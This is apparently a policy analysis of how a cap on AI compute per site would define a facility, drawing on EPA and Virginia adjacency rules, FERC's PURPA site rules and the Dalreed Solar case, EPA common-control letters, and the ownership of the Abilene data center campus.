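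The final rule, EPA's *Source Determination for Certain Emission Units in the Oil and Natural Gas* (2016), follows the states. If the equipment is in the same industrial grouping and under common control, it works like this:

- Equipment on the same surface site, such as one gravel pad, is adjacent.
- Equipment on different surface sites is adjacent if the sites are within a quarter of a mile of each other and share equipment.
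- Equipment on sites farther apart is not adjacent, even if the sites share equipment.

Shared equipment includes storage tanks and machinery that removes water from gas. Two wells that feed the same pipeline don't count as sharing equipment if they have no processing or storage equipment in common. This functional test is much narrower than asking whether two operations depend on each other, and a regulator needs to apply it only inside the quarter-mile limit.

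The distance is partly a convention. Commenters suggested distances from 44 feet to a mile. EPA chose a quarter of a mile because states already used it and because wells are commonly spaced that far apart, which is the length of one side of a square 40-acre lease. Data halls have no comparable standard spacing, so a cap on AI sites would need a different reason for the distance it uses.

One commenter warned that companies would spread out to escape the limit. EPA thought this unlikely, because the location of the oil and gas, state spacing rules and landowners' restrictions have more influence on where companies drill. Land, power and permits also limit where a data center can go, but its developer isn't tied to an underground deposit and so has more freedom to move a hall 100 meters.

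A boundary that was too narrow would also have done less harm under EPA's rules than it might under a compute cap. Most new equipment has to meet federal emission standards whether or not it belongs to a major source, and state rules apply to smaller sources. EPA concluded that grouping more distant equipment would bring little environmental benefit. A compute cap might have no other rules to supplement it, in which case nothing else would limit a hall that was outside the boundary and under the cap by itself.

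### Virginia's bands for data centers

Northern Virginia has many data centers close together, and developers often build new ones near existing ones. The Virginia Department of Environmental Quality's *Data Center Air Permits Guidelines* (2025) therefore gives distances for deciding when neighboring facilities count as adjacent. A single facility can include several buildings, and the distances are measured between property boundaries. They apply to facilities under common ownership.

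| Distance between property boundaries | How Virginia generally treats the facilities |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.125 miles (about 200 m) | Adjacent |
| 0.125 to 0.25 miles | Case by case, using the "common sense notion of a plant" |
| 0.25 miles (about 400 m) or more | Not adjacent |

The guidelines do not explain why these numbers were chosen, though the outer one matches the oil and gas rule. They are also not binding. The department says it cannot promise that any distance will always make facilities separate, and that it may have to revisit a decision if property lines or ownership change.

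The middle band is a sensible compromise for a permit office. Developers well outside it can plan with some confidence, and officials use their judgment only in doubtful cases. Under a compute cap, the same band would lead to disputes, because a developer in it could not know before buying land whether two halls would share one allowance. Case-by-case decisions need published reasons and a quick ruling in advance. Virginia DEQ does not offer advance rulings, because it will not approve a project before it has a complete application.

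Both rules use much shorter distances than Epoch AI's 10 km rule of thumb. Two sites 5 km apart with the same owner could be one data center in Epoch's database, but under Virginia's guidelines they would generally be two sources. The shorter distances work for deciding whether neighboring plants count as one, but they would do little to stop a company from splitting one very large project across several sites.

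### When A is near B and B is near C

A distance rule also has to cover chains of buildings. Suppose a company builds three halls in a straight line, each on its own property with other people's land in between. Measured center to center, hall B is 0.2 miles from both hall A and hall C, so A and C are 0.4 miles apart. Each hall holds 40,000 H100e, the cap is 100,000 H100e per facility, and halls within 0.25 miles of each other count together.

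The distance rule does not say whether A and C belong to the same facility. There are at least three ways to count:

| Method | What counts together | Total (H100e) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the chain | A, B and C | 120,000 | Over the cap |
| Require every pair to be close | A and B, with C separate | 80,000 and 40,000 | Legal |
| Draw a circle around each hall | A's circle: A and B | 80,000 | Legal |
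| | B's circle: A, B and C | 120,000 | Over the cap |
| | C's circle: B and C | 80,000 | Legal |

If every pair of buildings in a site must be close, B could be grouped with either A or C. If C held 70,000 H100e instead of 40,000, that choice would determine whether the buildings complied with the cap. B and C together would have 110,000, which is over the cap, while A and B together would have 80,000 and C would be legal by itself. A company would naturally group B with A. A law that uses this method has to specify who chooses, or require the grouping that gives the highest total for a single site.

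With circles, the order of construction can matter. If the regulator draws a circle only around the newest hall, the company can build A, then B, then C, because C's circle contains only 80,000 H100e. If it builds A, then C, then B, the regulator will refuse B, even though the finished project would be the same. To avoid this, the regulator has to redraw the circles around the existing halls whenever a new one goes up.

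Following the chain avoids both problems, but twenty halls spaced 0.2 miles apart would then count as one facility 3.8 miles long. The 2023 executive order accepted chains of network links when it used the word "transitively", but a company had to install each of those links. Under a distance rule, buildings are linked just by being close together, so a new building can join two groups that were separate before.

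A company could also break the chain by slightly widening some of the gaps. If it arranged the twenty halls in pairs, with 0.2 miles between the halls in each pair and 0.26 miles between one pair and the next, each pair would be a separate facility with 80,000 H100e. All twenty halls would be legal, with a total of 800,000 H100e, eight times the cap. The row would grow by only about 14%, from 3.8 to 4.34 miles. Any rule based only on a short distance has this weakness, whichever way it handles chains.

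### How the oil and gas rule treats chains

EPA asked the public about this problem, which it called "daisy chaining". Most commenters opposed following the chain, because a source could then extend for dozens of miles. The agency agreed, noting that such a source might even cross into another regulator's territory. EPA explained its method with an example of four well sites that have the same operator:

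- **Site A** has storage tanks.
- **Site B** is within a quarter of a mile of A and sends water to A's tanks. A and B are one source.
- **Site C** is within a quarter of a mile of B but not of A. It shares no equipment with B, so it is a separate source. It would stay separate even if it used A's tanks, because it is too far from A.
- **Site D** is within a quarter of a mile of A but not of B or C, and it uses A's tanks. It joins A and B.

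EPA compares A to a hub and B and D to spokes. The spokes can be more than a quarter of a mile apart, as long as each is within that distance of the hub. A source with one hub can span about half a mile between the centers of its outermost sites, but it can't keep expanding by adding each site's neighbors.

Under this rule, whether the three data halls count as one facility depends on where their shared equipment is. If B has a cooling plant that serves all three halls, B is the hub and the facility has 120,000 H100e, which is over the cap. If the cooling plant is at A, then A and B form one facility and C is separate, because C is 0.4 miles from A. The company could therefore comply by moving the cooling plant from B to A, without removing any chips. It could also give each hall its own cooling, which would make all three separate facilities.

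The example leaves out a harder case, in which B uses a cooling plant at A and C uses a different one at B. Each neighboring pair is close enough and shares equipment, so the rule's wording seems to join A to B and B to C. EPA's refusal to follow chains suggests that A and C should stay separate, but then it is unclear whether B belongs with A or with C. EPA accepted that it could not eliminate all case-by-case decisions, but a cap would need to specify the answer in its text because a company could copy the layout many times.

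### Where the measurement starts

The choice of measuring point makes little difference for small well sites, but it matters for large campuses. States told EPA that property boundaries are the most relevant starting point for air quality, while oil and gas companies preferred the center of the site. EPA chose the center of the equipment because officials can locate it easily, even where there is no fence. Virginia chose property boundaries for data centers.

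Suppose a company owns two square properties, each 800 meters on a side, with a 100-meter strip of public land between them. Each property has one hall, 200 meters wide. The table gives the distance between the two by three methods, first with the halls centered on their properties and then against the edges nearest each other. It also gives the result of applying Virginia's bands to each distance.

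| Measured between | Halls in the middle | Halls at the near edges |
|---|---|---|
| Property boundaries | 0.06 miles: adjacent | 0.06 miles: adjacent |
| Nearest walls | 0.43 miles: not adjacent | 0.06 miles: adjacent |
| Centers of the halls | 0.56 miles: not adjacent | 0.19 miles: case by case |

Where the halls stand doesn't affect whether they count as one site if the test is property boundaries, but under the other two methods the company can control the result by choosing where to build.

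Another flaw of measuring from the center is that a company can turn one facility into two by expanding it. The halls at the near edges have centers 300 meters apart. If the company doubles the capacity on one property by adding an equal hall 500 meters farther back, the center of that property's equipment moves back by 250 meters. The two centers are then 550 meters, or 0.34 miles, apart, which is beyond a quarter-mile limit.

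The size of real campuses makes the center an even less suitable point to measure from. If Stargate Abilene's 3.5 square kilometers formed a square, each side would be about 1.9 km. Two such campuses sharing a fence would have centers about 1.9 km apart, more than four times the quarter-mile limit. The three-part test avoids this problem by covering contiguous properties as well as adjacent ones, and a cap that used a distance would need to do the same.

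One weakness of using property boundaries is that a company can change them without moving a building. Under the three-part test, two halls on one property count together however far apart they are, so halls 2.6 km apart, at opposite corners of a square the size of the Abilene campus, would be on one site. But if the company sold a strip of land 410 meters wide across the middle, the two remaining properties would be just over 0.25 miles apart, and Virginia would generally treat them as separate. The common control condition might still join them if the buyer were an affiliate, but a sale to an unrelated buyer would be harder to challenge.

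A cap could remove much of the benefit of selling land between halls by using the property lines from a fixed date before the law was proposed. A regulator would need land records to apply that rule.

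## What happened when US energy law capped plant size per site?

Air permitting rules group equipment to decide how strictly to review a plant. The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA) is closer to a compute cap because it sets a maximum capacity per site. A small renewable power plant gets special benefits under PURPA only if its capacity, "together with any other facilities located at the same site", is no more than 80 MW. Congress left the definition of a site to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity sales.

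The main benefit is a guaranteed buyer. Utilities must buy a qualifying plant's power for what it would otherwise have cost them to generate it or buy it elsewhere, as the Ninth Circuit's *Solar Energy Industries Association v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023) explains. Many qualifying plants are also exempt from some federal and state regulation.

### The one-mile rule

In 1980 FERC decided to treat two plants as one site if they were within one mile of each other, used the same energy resource (such as sun or wind) and had the same owner, and added their capacities together. Plants more than a mile apart always counted as separate sites, even if one company had planned them together.

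FERC admitted that the one-mile distance was "essentially arbitrary", but it preferred a fixed line because it thought letting opponents dispute the line case by case would be "burdensome and confusing". It once treated three hydroelectric plants as three sites because they were more than a mile apart, although they shared a single federal license. In 2012, the law firm Stoel Rives reported, FERC confirmed that the one-mile rule was a safe harbor, so nobody could argue that plants more than a mile apart were a single site.

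FERC could waive the rule for good cause when plants were closer together. It did so for three groups of wind turbines on separate ridges, but refused for a generator 600 to 700 feet from an existing one.

### Large projects in 80 MW pieces

The fixed line gave developers an obvious way to split a project. A 400 MW solar project could become five 80 MW plants, each slightly more than a mile from the next, and all five would qualify. Utility Dive reported complaints that developers were building neighboring 80 MW plants that should have counted as one project.

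Con Edison told FERC that there was little or no evidence of this problem, and the developer sPower asked how a company that complied with a clear line could be circumventing it. FERC conceded that the practice might not be "an everyday occurrence", but it cited specific projects and decided that the risk justified a new rule.

sPower's point would apply to a compute cap too. If the law gives an exact distance, a company that builds just beyond it has obeyed the law. A regulator that wants to count the two halls together anyway needs a power to look at more than distance, and it needs that power before the company builds.

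### Order 872's three bands

FERC gave itself that power in July 2020 with Order 872 (FERC, 2020), which kept the line at one mile and added another at ten miles (16 km).

| Distance between plants | How FERC treats them | Can anyone dispute it? |
|---|---|---|
| One mile or less | Same site | No, but FERC can grant a waiver |
| More than one mile but less than ten | Presumed to be separate sites | Yes, with evidence that they are at the same site |
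| Ten miles or more | Separate sites | No |

FERC presumes that plants in its middle band are separate, so a developer knows that its plants will count as separate unless someone objects and proves otherwise. Virginia's air permitting guidelines also have a middle band, but they leave the answer there open.

A longer distance makes splitting more expensive but doesn't prevent it. The earlier row of twenty data halls, split into pairs to escape a quarter-mile limit, was 4.34 miles long. It would have to be about 11 miles long to escape a one-mile limit, and 92 miles long to escape a ten-mile limit. Supplying land, power and staff would be much harder along a 92-mile row than along a 4-mile one.

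The bands apply only to affiliated plants that use the same energy resource, so a solar plant and a wind farm next to it count separately even if one company owns both. A compute cap should not copy the same-resource condition by, for example, adding up only chips of the same type, because a company could then fill one hall with Nvidia chips and the next with Google's and get a separate allowance for each.

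FERC also counts only affiliates that are themselves qualifying plants. A compute cap that similarly counted only registered halls would give companies a reason to leave halls unregistered.

FERC measures the horizontal distance between the nearest edges of the two plants' generating equipment. For solar plants, it measures between the closest panels or inverters (devices that convert the panels' current for the grid), and for wind farms, between the closest towers, ignoring the blades. FERC considered measuring from the center of each plant but worried that developers could easily manipulate that measurement. The equivalent for data centers would be the distance between the nearest racks, so a cooling plant or substation between two halls would not reduce the measured distance.

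### Evidence that two plants share a site

In the middle band, FERC looks at two groups of factors:

- Physical factors include shared land or leases, access roads, permits, control systems, transformers and grid connections.
- Ownership and business factors include a common owner, operator, customer or source of financing, and shared engineering or procurement contracts. FERC also considers whether the same company built both plants within 12 months, and whether they signed sales agreements or started operating within 12 months of each other.

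The list is not complete, and no single factor decides a case. Solar developers objected that many of these factors also apply to unrelated plants. Few companies maintain solar plants in some regions, lenders often finance a group of distant projects together, and separate owners share grid connections to save money. SEIA (2020), the solar industry's trade association, complained that FERC was replacing objective facts with "amorphous considerations".

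In Order 872-A, which answered requests to reconsider the rule, FERC (2020) said it could dismiss a protest based only on common maintenance or financing. That is reasonable, but a developer still can't tell which combination of factors would be enough for a protest to succeed. A list of factors for data halls would have the same problem if it included things most of the industry shares, such as a chip supplier. A short list that specified which factors mattered most would work better.

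### Who has to prove it?

The procedure matters as much as the factors, because it decides who wins when the evidence is incomplete. It has four steps:

1. The owner certifies its own plant by filing a form that lists affiliated qualifying plants less than ten miles away. The certification takes effect immediately, and the owner can include reasons why its plants are separate.
2. Anyone with an interest has 30 days to protest without paying a fee. The protest must include enough facts and documents to show that the plant does not qualify, if the owner has no answer to them.
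3. If the protest meets that standard, the burden of proof moves to the owner, who has 30 days to reply.
4. FERC has 90 days from the protest to decide. It can take 60 days more, and longer if it asks for information. If it misses the final deadline, the protest fails.

The plant keeps its status throughout. Opponents can still file a petition after the 30 days, but they have to pay a fee. Once FERC has ruled in a plant's favor, anyone who protests later has to show that circumstances have changed.

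FERC refused to let challengers demand documents from the owner, even though the owner has most of the evidence. The system can still work because the challenger is often the utility that has to buy the power. The utility has money at stake and sees the plants' connection requests and sales contracts.

A compute cap would have no obvious equivalent. The utility that supplies a data center profits from selling it power, and it can't see how the chips are networked. Rivals might want to complain but would know even less. The regulator would have to investigate on its own, or the law would have to make the owner prove that its halls are separate.

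### When a plant has to file again

An owner must recertify a plant when important facts on its form change, but opponents can protest the recertification only if the change is substantive. FERC's examples of substantive changes are an increase in capacity of at least 5% or 1 MW, whichever is greater, and an increase of at least 10% in an owner's share. A new street address is not substantive. Plants certified under the one-mile rule keep its protection until they make a substantive change.

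In a later case, FERC compared a plant's capacity with its most recent certification, not its first. A company could try to exploit this with a series of small increases. Five increases of 4% each, all below the 5% threshold, would take a 40 MW plant to 48.7 MW. FERC could still object, because it decides case by case which changes are substantive. But a cap with a fixed threshold should measure growth from a fixed starting date.

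FERC made one exception that lets small changes add up before a company must file, for companies that own solar panels on the roofs of many homes. All of one company's panels within a mile count together, so every new roof could require a new filing. FERC allowed these companies to file quarterly, and only after their changes total more than 1 MW. Under a compute cap, a cloud company with small server rooms across a city would face the same burden of frequent filings, unless the law ignored rooms below a minimum size.

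### The challenge in court

SEIA and several environmental groups asked the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit to strike down Order 872. In September 2023 the court rejected all their objections to the site rule and upheld it.

The challengers first objected that "site" refers to a physical place, so FERC could not consider ownership or contracts. FERC replied that it had already considered ownership and energy resource in its 1980 rule. The court agreed that "site" usually relates to location, but said that distance alone doesn't settle the question. It reasoned that people would not normally say a zoo and a reservoir just over a mile apart were at the same site, but would say so of the zoo and reservoir in Central Park.

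The Sixth Circuit had rejected a similar argument from EPA about the word "adjacent". The main difference is that PURPA refers to the same site "as determined by the Commission", which the Ninth Circuit read as giving FERC broad discretion. A compute cap could likewise let its regulator decide what counts as the same site.

The challengers also called ten miles arbitrary, since FERC could just as well have chosen three, five or seventeen. They pointed out that the area within ten miles of a plant is 100 times the area within one mile. FERC replied that the wider circle was not an exclusion zone, because plants inside it were still presumed separate. NorthWestern, a Montana utility, had argued that ten miles was too short for such a large state. The court compared the choice to a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, which isn't arbitrary just because 50 or 60 would work equally well.

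This makes a number easier to defend in court, but it doesn't make ten miles the right distance for data centers. FERC explained that ten miles was far enough to assume that plants were separate. It didn't derive the distance from how power plants work together.

The last major objection was that developers had relied on the one-mile rule when they chose where to build. One group of hydroelectric owners described three plants nine miles apart with a combined capacity of more than 80 MW. After a minor change of ownership, all three could lose their status and default on their loans. The court found that FERC had considered these interests and reduced the harm by protecting existing plants until they changed substantively. It also held that the new rule was not retroactive, because it had consequences only for future filings.

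The court ruled against FERC on one point, holding that it should have assessed the rule's environmental effects first, but left the rule in force while FERC did so. Steptoe's *FERC Staff's Environmental Assessment in Response to Ninth Circuit's Order No. 872* gives October 2025 as the deadline for comments on the resulting assessment.

The majority relied on *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024. Bracewell's *DC Circuit Charts Path On FERC Orders In Loper Bright Era* (2025) predicts that a different FERC rule will therefore face a new test. The site rule might well survive such a test, because Judge Patrick Bumatay declined to use *Chevron* and still voted to uphold the rule, based on the text of PURPA.

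### Dalreed Solar's three plants

Dalreed Solar in Oregon was apparently the first plant to lose its status under the new factors, according to JD Supra. Energy of Utah planned it as a 40 MW plant, along with two 80 MW plants 1.75 and 6.26 miles away. The three plants totaled 200 MW, two and a half times the limit. Portland General Electric, the utility that would have had to buy the power, filed a protest.

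FERC's *Order Revoking Status as a Qualifying Small Power Production Facility* (2022) found that Dalreed was at the same site as the other two plants. All three had the same owner, operator, landlord and customer, and they shared transformers and a single 200 MW request to connect to the grid. Dalreed replied that its land was in a different county and needed its own permits. FERC gave this little weight, partly because the landlord's farm crossed the county line.

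Dalreed also argued that it shared a connection only because its plans with another utility had failed. A study for that utility had estimated that connecting would cost $77 million and take ten years. FERC said that only the current plan mattered. For the same reason, it refused to approve the plant on the condition that Energy of Utah would later sell it. It also refused a waiver, because Dalreed had not shown that its location was uniquely sunny, the way certain ridges are uniquely windy.

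The case shows how a company can respond to a published factor. The utility pointed out that, after it protested, Dalreed had delayed its planned opening by six months. The new date was about 14 months after the other plants', which is outside FERC's 12-month window. Dalreed attributed the delay to a tax change and its switch of utility. FERC did not rely on the opening dates, and the other evidence was strong enough without them.

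Dalreed might have avoided the protest if it had not changed its capacity. It first certified at 40 MW in June 2020, before the new rule, then cut to 20 MW and later went back to 40 MW. FERC treated the return to 40 MW as a substantive change because the capacity had doubled since the last filing.

FERC revoked only Dalreed's status. The two 80 MW plants kept theirs because their certifications were not under review, although together they had twice the permitted capacity. FERC's test starts from the plant that is filing and looks for affiliates around it. A compute regulator that applied such a test only to the newest data hall could find that three halls were one facility and still leave the other two running with combined compute above the cap.

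### Newer disputes over records and capacity

FERC can find affiliated plants only if it knows who owns them. Steptoe's *Dalreed Solar* warns that developers may be tempted to delay revealing their affiliates until they need qualifying status.

In February 2026 FERC increased the penalty for out-of-date records. Plants of 20 MW or less now lose their exemption from federal rate rules while their ownership information is wrong, and may have to pay interest on the revenue they collected in that time (Nixon Peabody, *FERC small QFs immediately lose FPA exemptions when certifications become inaccurate*, 2026). Gamache, Shapiro and Plunkett call the decision's legal basis "highly questionable" because reporting a new owner isn't a condition for qualifying (*FERC Declares QFs Lose Exemptions if Ownership Information is Outdated*, 2026). A compute cap could avoid that dispute by making accurate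 ownership records an explicit condition of a hall's permit.

Another dispute was about what the 80 MW limit measures. A solar plant in Montana had panels that could generate up to 160 MW of direct current, but FERC certified it because the plant as a whole could send no more than 80 MW to the grid. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld this decision, in a ruling summarized in Environmental Law Reporter's *Solar Energy Industries Ass'n v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025). The same question would arise if a data center had 1.2 million H100e of chips but only enough power to run 1 million H100e at once. A cap has to specify whether it limits the chips a company installs or the chips it can run at once.

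### Losing a benefit and losing permission to build

When FERC revoked Dalreed's status, it noted that Energy of Utah could still build the plant. The company had only lost the right to make the utility buy its power at the price PURPA guarantees. Under a compute cap, a hall that put its facility over the limit could not legally operate, though its owner could build it somewhere else.

Companies would therefore have more reason to split their projects and to fight the regulator in court. A mistake by the regulator would also do more harm, because a solar developer that loses its status can look for another buyer, while a company with a finished data hall might have to leave it empty or remove the chips.

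Self-certification would be risky for the same reason. FERC can let a plant keep its status during a dispute because the worst outcome is that a utility pays for some power it didn't have to buy. Under a compute cap, a hall could train a model while the regulator was still deciding whether the hall was legal. Requiring a ruling before construction would be safer, and a deadline would keep the regulator from blocking a project by doing nothing.

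FERC's presumption that plants are separate suits a law meant to encourage small plants. A compute cap would have the opposite aim, so its drafters could reverse the presumption in the middle band. Suppose one company owns two halls three miles apart, each with its own grid connection, and outsiders don't know whether a fast network joins them. Under FERC's approach, a challenger would probably fail for lack of evidence, and each hall would get its own allowance. With the presumption reversed, the halls would share one allowance unless the company produced network plans and contracts showing they were separate.

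## Do halls with different owners on shared land count as one?

FERC adds power plants together only if their owners are affiliated, so two unrelated companies can each build an 80 MW plant side by side. This kind of condition is harder to apply to an AI campus, where one company may own the land, another the buildings and a third the chips, and a fourth may use the chips. The campus at Abilene, Texas, has all of these parties, and since March 2026 it has also had a neighbor with a different tenant.

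### Who owns what at Abilene

The land belongs to Lancium, an energy company that also arranged a 1.2 GW grid connection for the site. The developer Crusoe built eight buildings there and leases them to Oracle, which runs the computing capacity for OpenAI, according to Baxtel's *OpenAI*, an industry directory page. Oracle owns the chips.

Crusoe has financial partners. Sacra, which researches private companies, lists $9.6 billion of debt from JPMorgan, $5 billion of equity from Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl, and a 15-year lease. It also lists a $7.1 billion construction loan for the second phase of a joint venture between Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure.

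The site has grown in three steps. The figures for area and power come from Crusoe (2025) and Crusoe (2026).

| Step | Buildings in total | Floor area in total | Power in total | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction began in June 2024 | 2 | 980,000 sq ft (91,000 m²) | Over 200 MW | Running since late 2025 |
| Crusoe announced six more in March 2025 | 8 | About 4 million sq ft (370,000 m²) | 1.2 GW | Six in use by September 2026, the last two probably since November |
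| Crusoe announced two more in March 2026 | 10 | Not announced | 2.1 GW | Crusoe expects to power up the first in mid-2027 |

Oracle told investors on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the last two started running around 1 November, based on how long an earlier building took to start running from a similar stage. About 206 MW of the 824 MW of IT power that Epoch gives for the campus therefore depends on that estimate.

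The two newest buildings were originally meant for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to expand to 2.1 GW, then chose to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Crusoe is now building the two buildings for Microsoft, along with a 900 MW power plant. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* lists Microsoft as the chips' owner and likely user, and projects 672 MW of IT power and 1.48 million H100e by the end of 2027. The two buildings would have less power than Oracle's eight but 45% more computing capacity, because their chips will be newer.

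In its announcement, Crusoe calls Microsoft's part a "new, dedicated" campus but also includes it in "the full Abilene site". O'Brien (2026), in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*, describes the two companies as "on the same tract of land". Lawyers in a dispute over a cap could quote these descriptions to argue for either one site or two.

### What do the two campuses share?

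The Oracle and Microsoft campuses share a developer and apparently a landowner, but each has its own gas plant. The plant at Oracle's campus can generate 350 MW, and Oracle has described it as a backup, since the halls draw mainly on the grid. Microsoft's plant will be more than twice as large, and Crusoe calls it "dedicated".

Oracle's campus has a 200 MW substation and a newer one of 1 GW. Their combined 1.2 GW matches both the grid connection and the power Crusoe planned for the first eight buildings, which suggests little is left over for Microsoft. But Crusoe expects the new plant and its batteries to support "grid resilience", so Microsoft's campus may have a grid connection too. Neither Crusoe nor O'Brien says whether the two campuses will share a connection or a substation.

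Even less is public about the data networks. Crusoe designed each of the first eight buildings to run up to 50,000 Nvidia chips on "a single integrated network fabric", meaning that every chip in a building can exchange data with all the others. That doesn't show how fast the links between buildings are, or whether any cable runs from Oracle's halls to Microsoft's. Satellite images can't show buried fiber, so a regulator would need the companies' network plans.

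### Counting Abilene five ways

A law could define whether the ten buildings count as one site by who owns the land, who develops or operates the buildings, who owns the hardware, who uses it, or what infrastructure the buildings share. The table gives the totals under each test once all ten buildings are running.

| Test | Facilities | Total power | IT power (MW) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Lancium: ten buildings | 2.1 GW | 1,496 | 2.50 million |
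| Developer or operator | Crusoe: ten buildings | 2.1 GW | 1,496 | 2.50 million |
| Hardware owner | Oracle: eight buildings | 1.2 GW | 824 | 1.02 million |
| | Microsoft: two buildings | 0.9 GW | 672 | 1.48 million |
| User | OpenAI: eight buildings | 1.2 GW | 824 | 1.02 million |
| | Microsoft (likely): two buildings | 0.9 GW | 672 | 1.48 million |
| Shared infrastructure | Unknown: ten buildings if the campuses share the relevant equipment, otherwise at least two facilities | 2.1 GW, or 1.2 and 0.9 GW or less | 1,496, or 824 and 672 or less | 2.50 million, or 1.02 and 1.48 million or less |

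The landowner's total assumes that Lancium also owns the land under Microsoft's halls, which Crusoe's announcement doesn't specify. Data Center Map's *Crusoe Abilene Microsoft Campus* and d-c-radar's *Every data center we’re tracking* give the same street address for the two campuses, but a shared address is weak evidence of who owns the land.

Under a cap of 1 GW of IT power, the site is 496 MW over the limit if the law counts by landowner or developer, but legal if it counts by hardware owner or user. Under a cap of 1.2 million H100e, Microsoft's two buildings would be over the limit by themselves, and the boundary would decide only whether Oracle's eight also violated the cap.

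If OpenAI and Oracle had kept to their plan, the site would have been one facility of ten buildings under all of the first four tests. Because the tenant changed, it is now two facilities under the tests for hardware owner and user, although Crusoe is still putting two buildings on the same land.

Grouping halls by user and grouping them by hardware owner give the same result at Abilene, but they could easily differ. Microsoft used to be OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. If it rented its Abilene halls to OpenAI, grouping by user would put all ten buildings together, while grouping by hardware owner would still split them into eight and two. If a fast network joined the halls, a limit on training runs would need to count all ten together.

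The developer test has the opposite problem. It makes Oracle and Microsoft share one allowance because they hired the same builder. If Microsoft had hired another company to build and run identical halls on the same plot, the test would count two sites, one with eight halls and one with two. The result also depends on whether the law defines the developer as the company that builds the halls or the one that owns them, because a joint venture that owns Oracle's buildings may have no stake in Microsoft's.

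Epoch AI lists two data centers at Abilene. Its working definition counts nearby buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator, so the two campuses are arguably one if Crusoe operates both.

### From dependence to the power to dictate

Air regulators have faced the same question for decades, because their three-part test for a single source requires "common control" and no federal rule defines the term. In 1980 EPA took guidance from a definition used by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which says control is the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through shares, a contract or some other means.

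By the mid-1990s, EPA had broadened its reading to include "restraining or directing influence", and officials looked at whether two firms shared workers, managers, equipment or pollution controls. They also looked at whether one firm depended on the other, for example because it had agreed to buy all of the other's output. EPA relied on such a relationship in a 1998 letter about the Coors brewery in Colorado and a power plant.

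This approach could take a long time. In New Jersey, EPA objected in November 2005 to a permit for a company that generated electricity from a landfill's gas, because the company and the landfill appeared to be under common control. EPA examined documents going back to 1985 and found common control in 2009. The landfill challenged that finding in a federal appeals court, as Midpage's *Ocean County Landfill Corp. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2011) describes. SCS Engineers' *The NWRA and SWANA React to EPA Region 2 Common Control Issue* (2016) reports that waste industry groups were still objecting to EPA's draft permit in January 2016.

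EPA (2018) narrowed its reading in the Meadowbrook letter. Meadowbrook Energy planned a plant in Pennsylvania to turn gas from a neighboring landfill into fuel. The properties touched and the businesses had the same industry code, so the only question was whether they were under common control. The landfill would normally get rid of its gas by sending it to Meadowbrook, and Meadowbrook would at first rely on the landfill for gas. But the landfill kept enough flares to burn all of its gas, and Meadowbrook was looking for other suppliers.

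EPA found that its earlier decisions could support either answer. It therefore replaced influence with a stricter test, under which one firm must be able to dictate decisions that affect which air pollution rules apply to the other firm or whether that firm complies with them. A firm can do this by giving orders, as a parent company does to a subsidiary, or by acting in a way that leaves the other firm no alternative. A contract can also give a firm this power. Dependence alone is not enough, nor is power over something irrelevant to pollution, such as the security guards one firm provides for a neighbor's plant.

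Under this reading, neither firm controlled the other. Meadowbrook could refuse the gas and force the landfill to burn it, but the landfill could do so in its own flares and still comply with its permit.

EPA mainly argued that treating the two as one source would be unfair. A landfill official might have to certify that Meadowbrook was obeying the rules without any access to its equipment, and the landfill could be liable for decisions it had no power to change.

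### Ameresco and the shared activity

Less than three months later, Wisconsin asked about a harder case. The energy company Ameresco generated electricity on the grounds of a landfill in Janesville and treated the landfill's gas before burning it. New federal rules were about to make the landfill responsible for monitoring that treatment. Ameresco could therefore dictate whether the landfill complied, and Wisconsin concluded that the landfill and Ameresco's plant were one source under the Meadowbrook letter.

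EPA (2018) disagreed, because controlling one activity is different from controlling a company. Its example was two manufacturers that run their plants independently but share a wastewater treatment plant for convenience. Treating everything they own as one source because they share one piece of equipment would not match the common sense notion of a plant.

The letter recommends assigning each shared activity to one source so that its emissions aren't counted twice. At Janesville, the gas treatment could be counted as part of the landfill, which had the legal duty to monitor it, while Ameresco's engines remained a separate source. EPA kept the option of treating companies with no corporate tie as one source if one controls a substantial part of the other's relevant operations.

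The same approach would work for some equipment at a data center. If Oracle and Microsoft shared a substation, a regulator could assign it to either campus without counting their chips together. If they shared a hall, the regulator could assign each rack to one company, so that no chip was counted twice.

### Is the narrow reading still in force?

EPA issued a new letter on the New Jersey dispute in July 2019, nearly 14 years after its first objection. According to *EPA Limits Meadowbrook and Ameresco Scope* (tburggraff, 2021), a very short law firm note, the letter "appeared to limit" further expansion of the two 2018 letters and gave states more latitude. States with approved permit programs already had the final say, since neither 2018 letter is binding.

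Both letters were still in EPA's index of source determinations when the agency updated it in March 2026. EPA marks some other documents in the index as withdrawn or vacated, but not these two. It also warns that a listed document may not reflect the agency's current views.

Despite a narrow federal reading, people evidently still argue that dependence should count, and the argument now extends to data centers. WilmerHale's *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged* (2026) reports that in July 2026 three environmental and consumer groups gave notice that they intended to sue over two data center campuses in San Antonio. The groups allege that the developers avoided a stricter review by splitting two gas plants and 151 backup diesel generators among several minor-source permits. WilmerHale expects such challenges particularly where a data center and a power plant are located together,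 were developed together or depend on each other economically.

### The narrow reading under a compute cap

Under a cap that borrowed the Meadowbrook test, two companies' halls would count as one facility if one company could dictate how much computing capacity the other installs or runs. Oracle and Microsoft presumably have no such power over each other, so Abilene would be at least two facilities. Each company could work this out from its own contracts before building anything.

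Crusoe's position is less clear and depends on the unit of the cap. Crusoe designed Microsoft's buildings for 336 MW of IT power each. If the cap is in megawatts, the developer's design largely determines whether a building can comply, and Crusoe arguably controls all ten. If the cap is in H100-equivalents, compliance depends on which chips are bought, and the chips' owner normally decides that.

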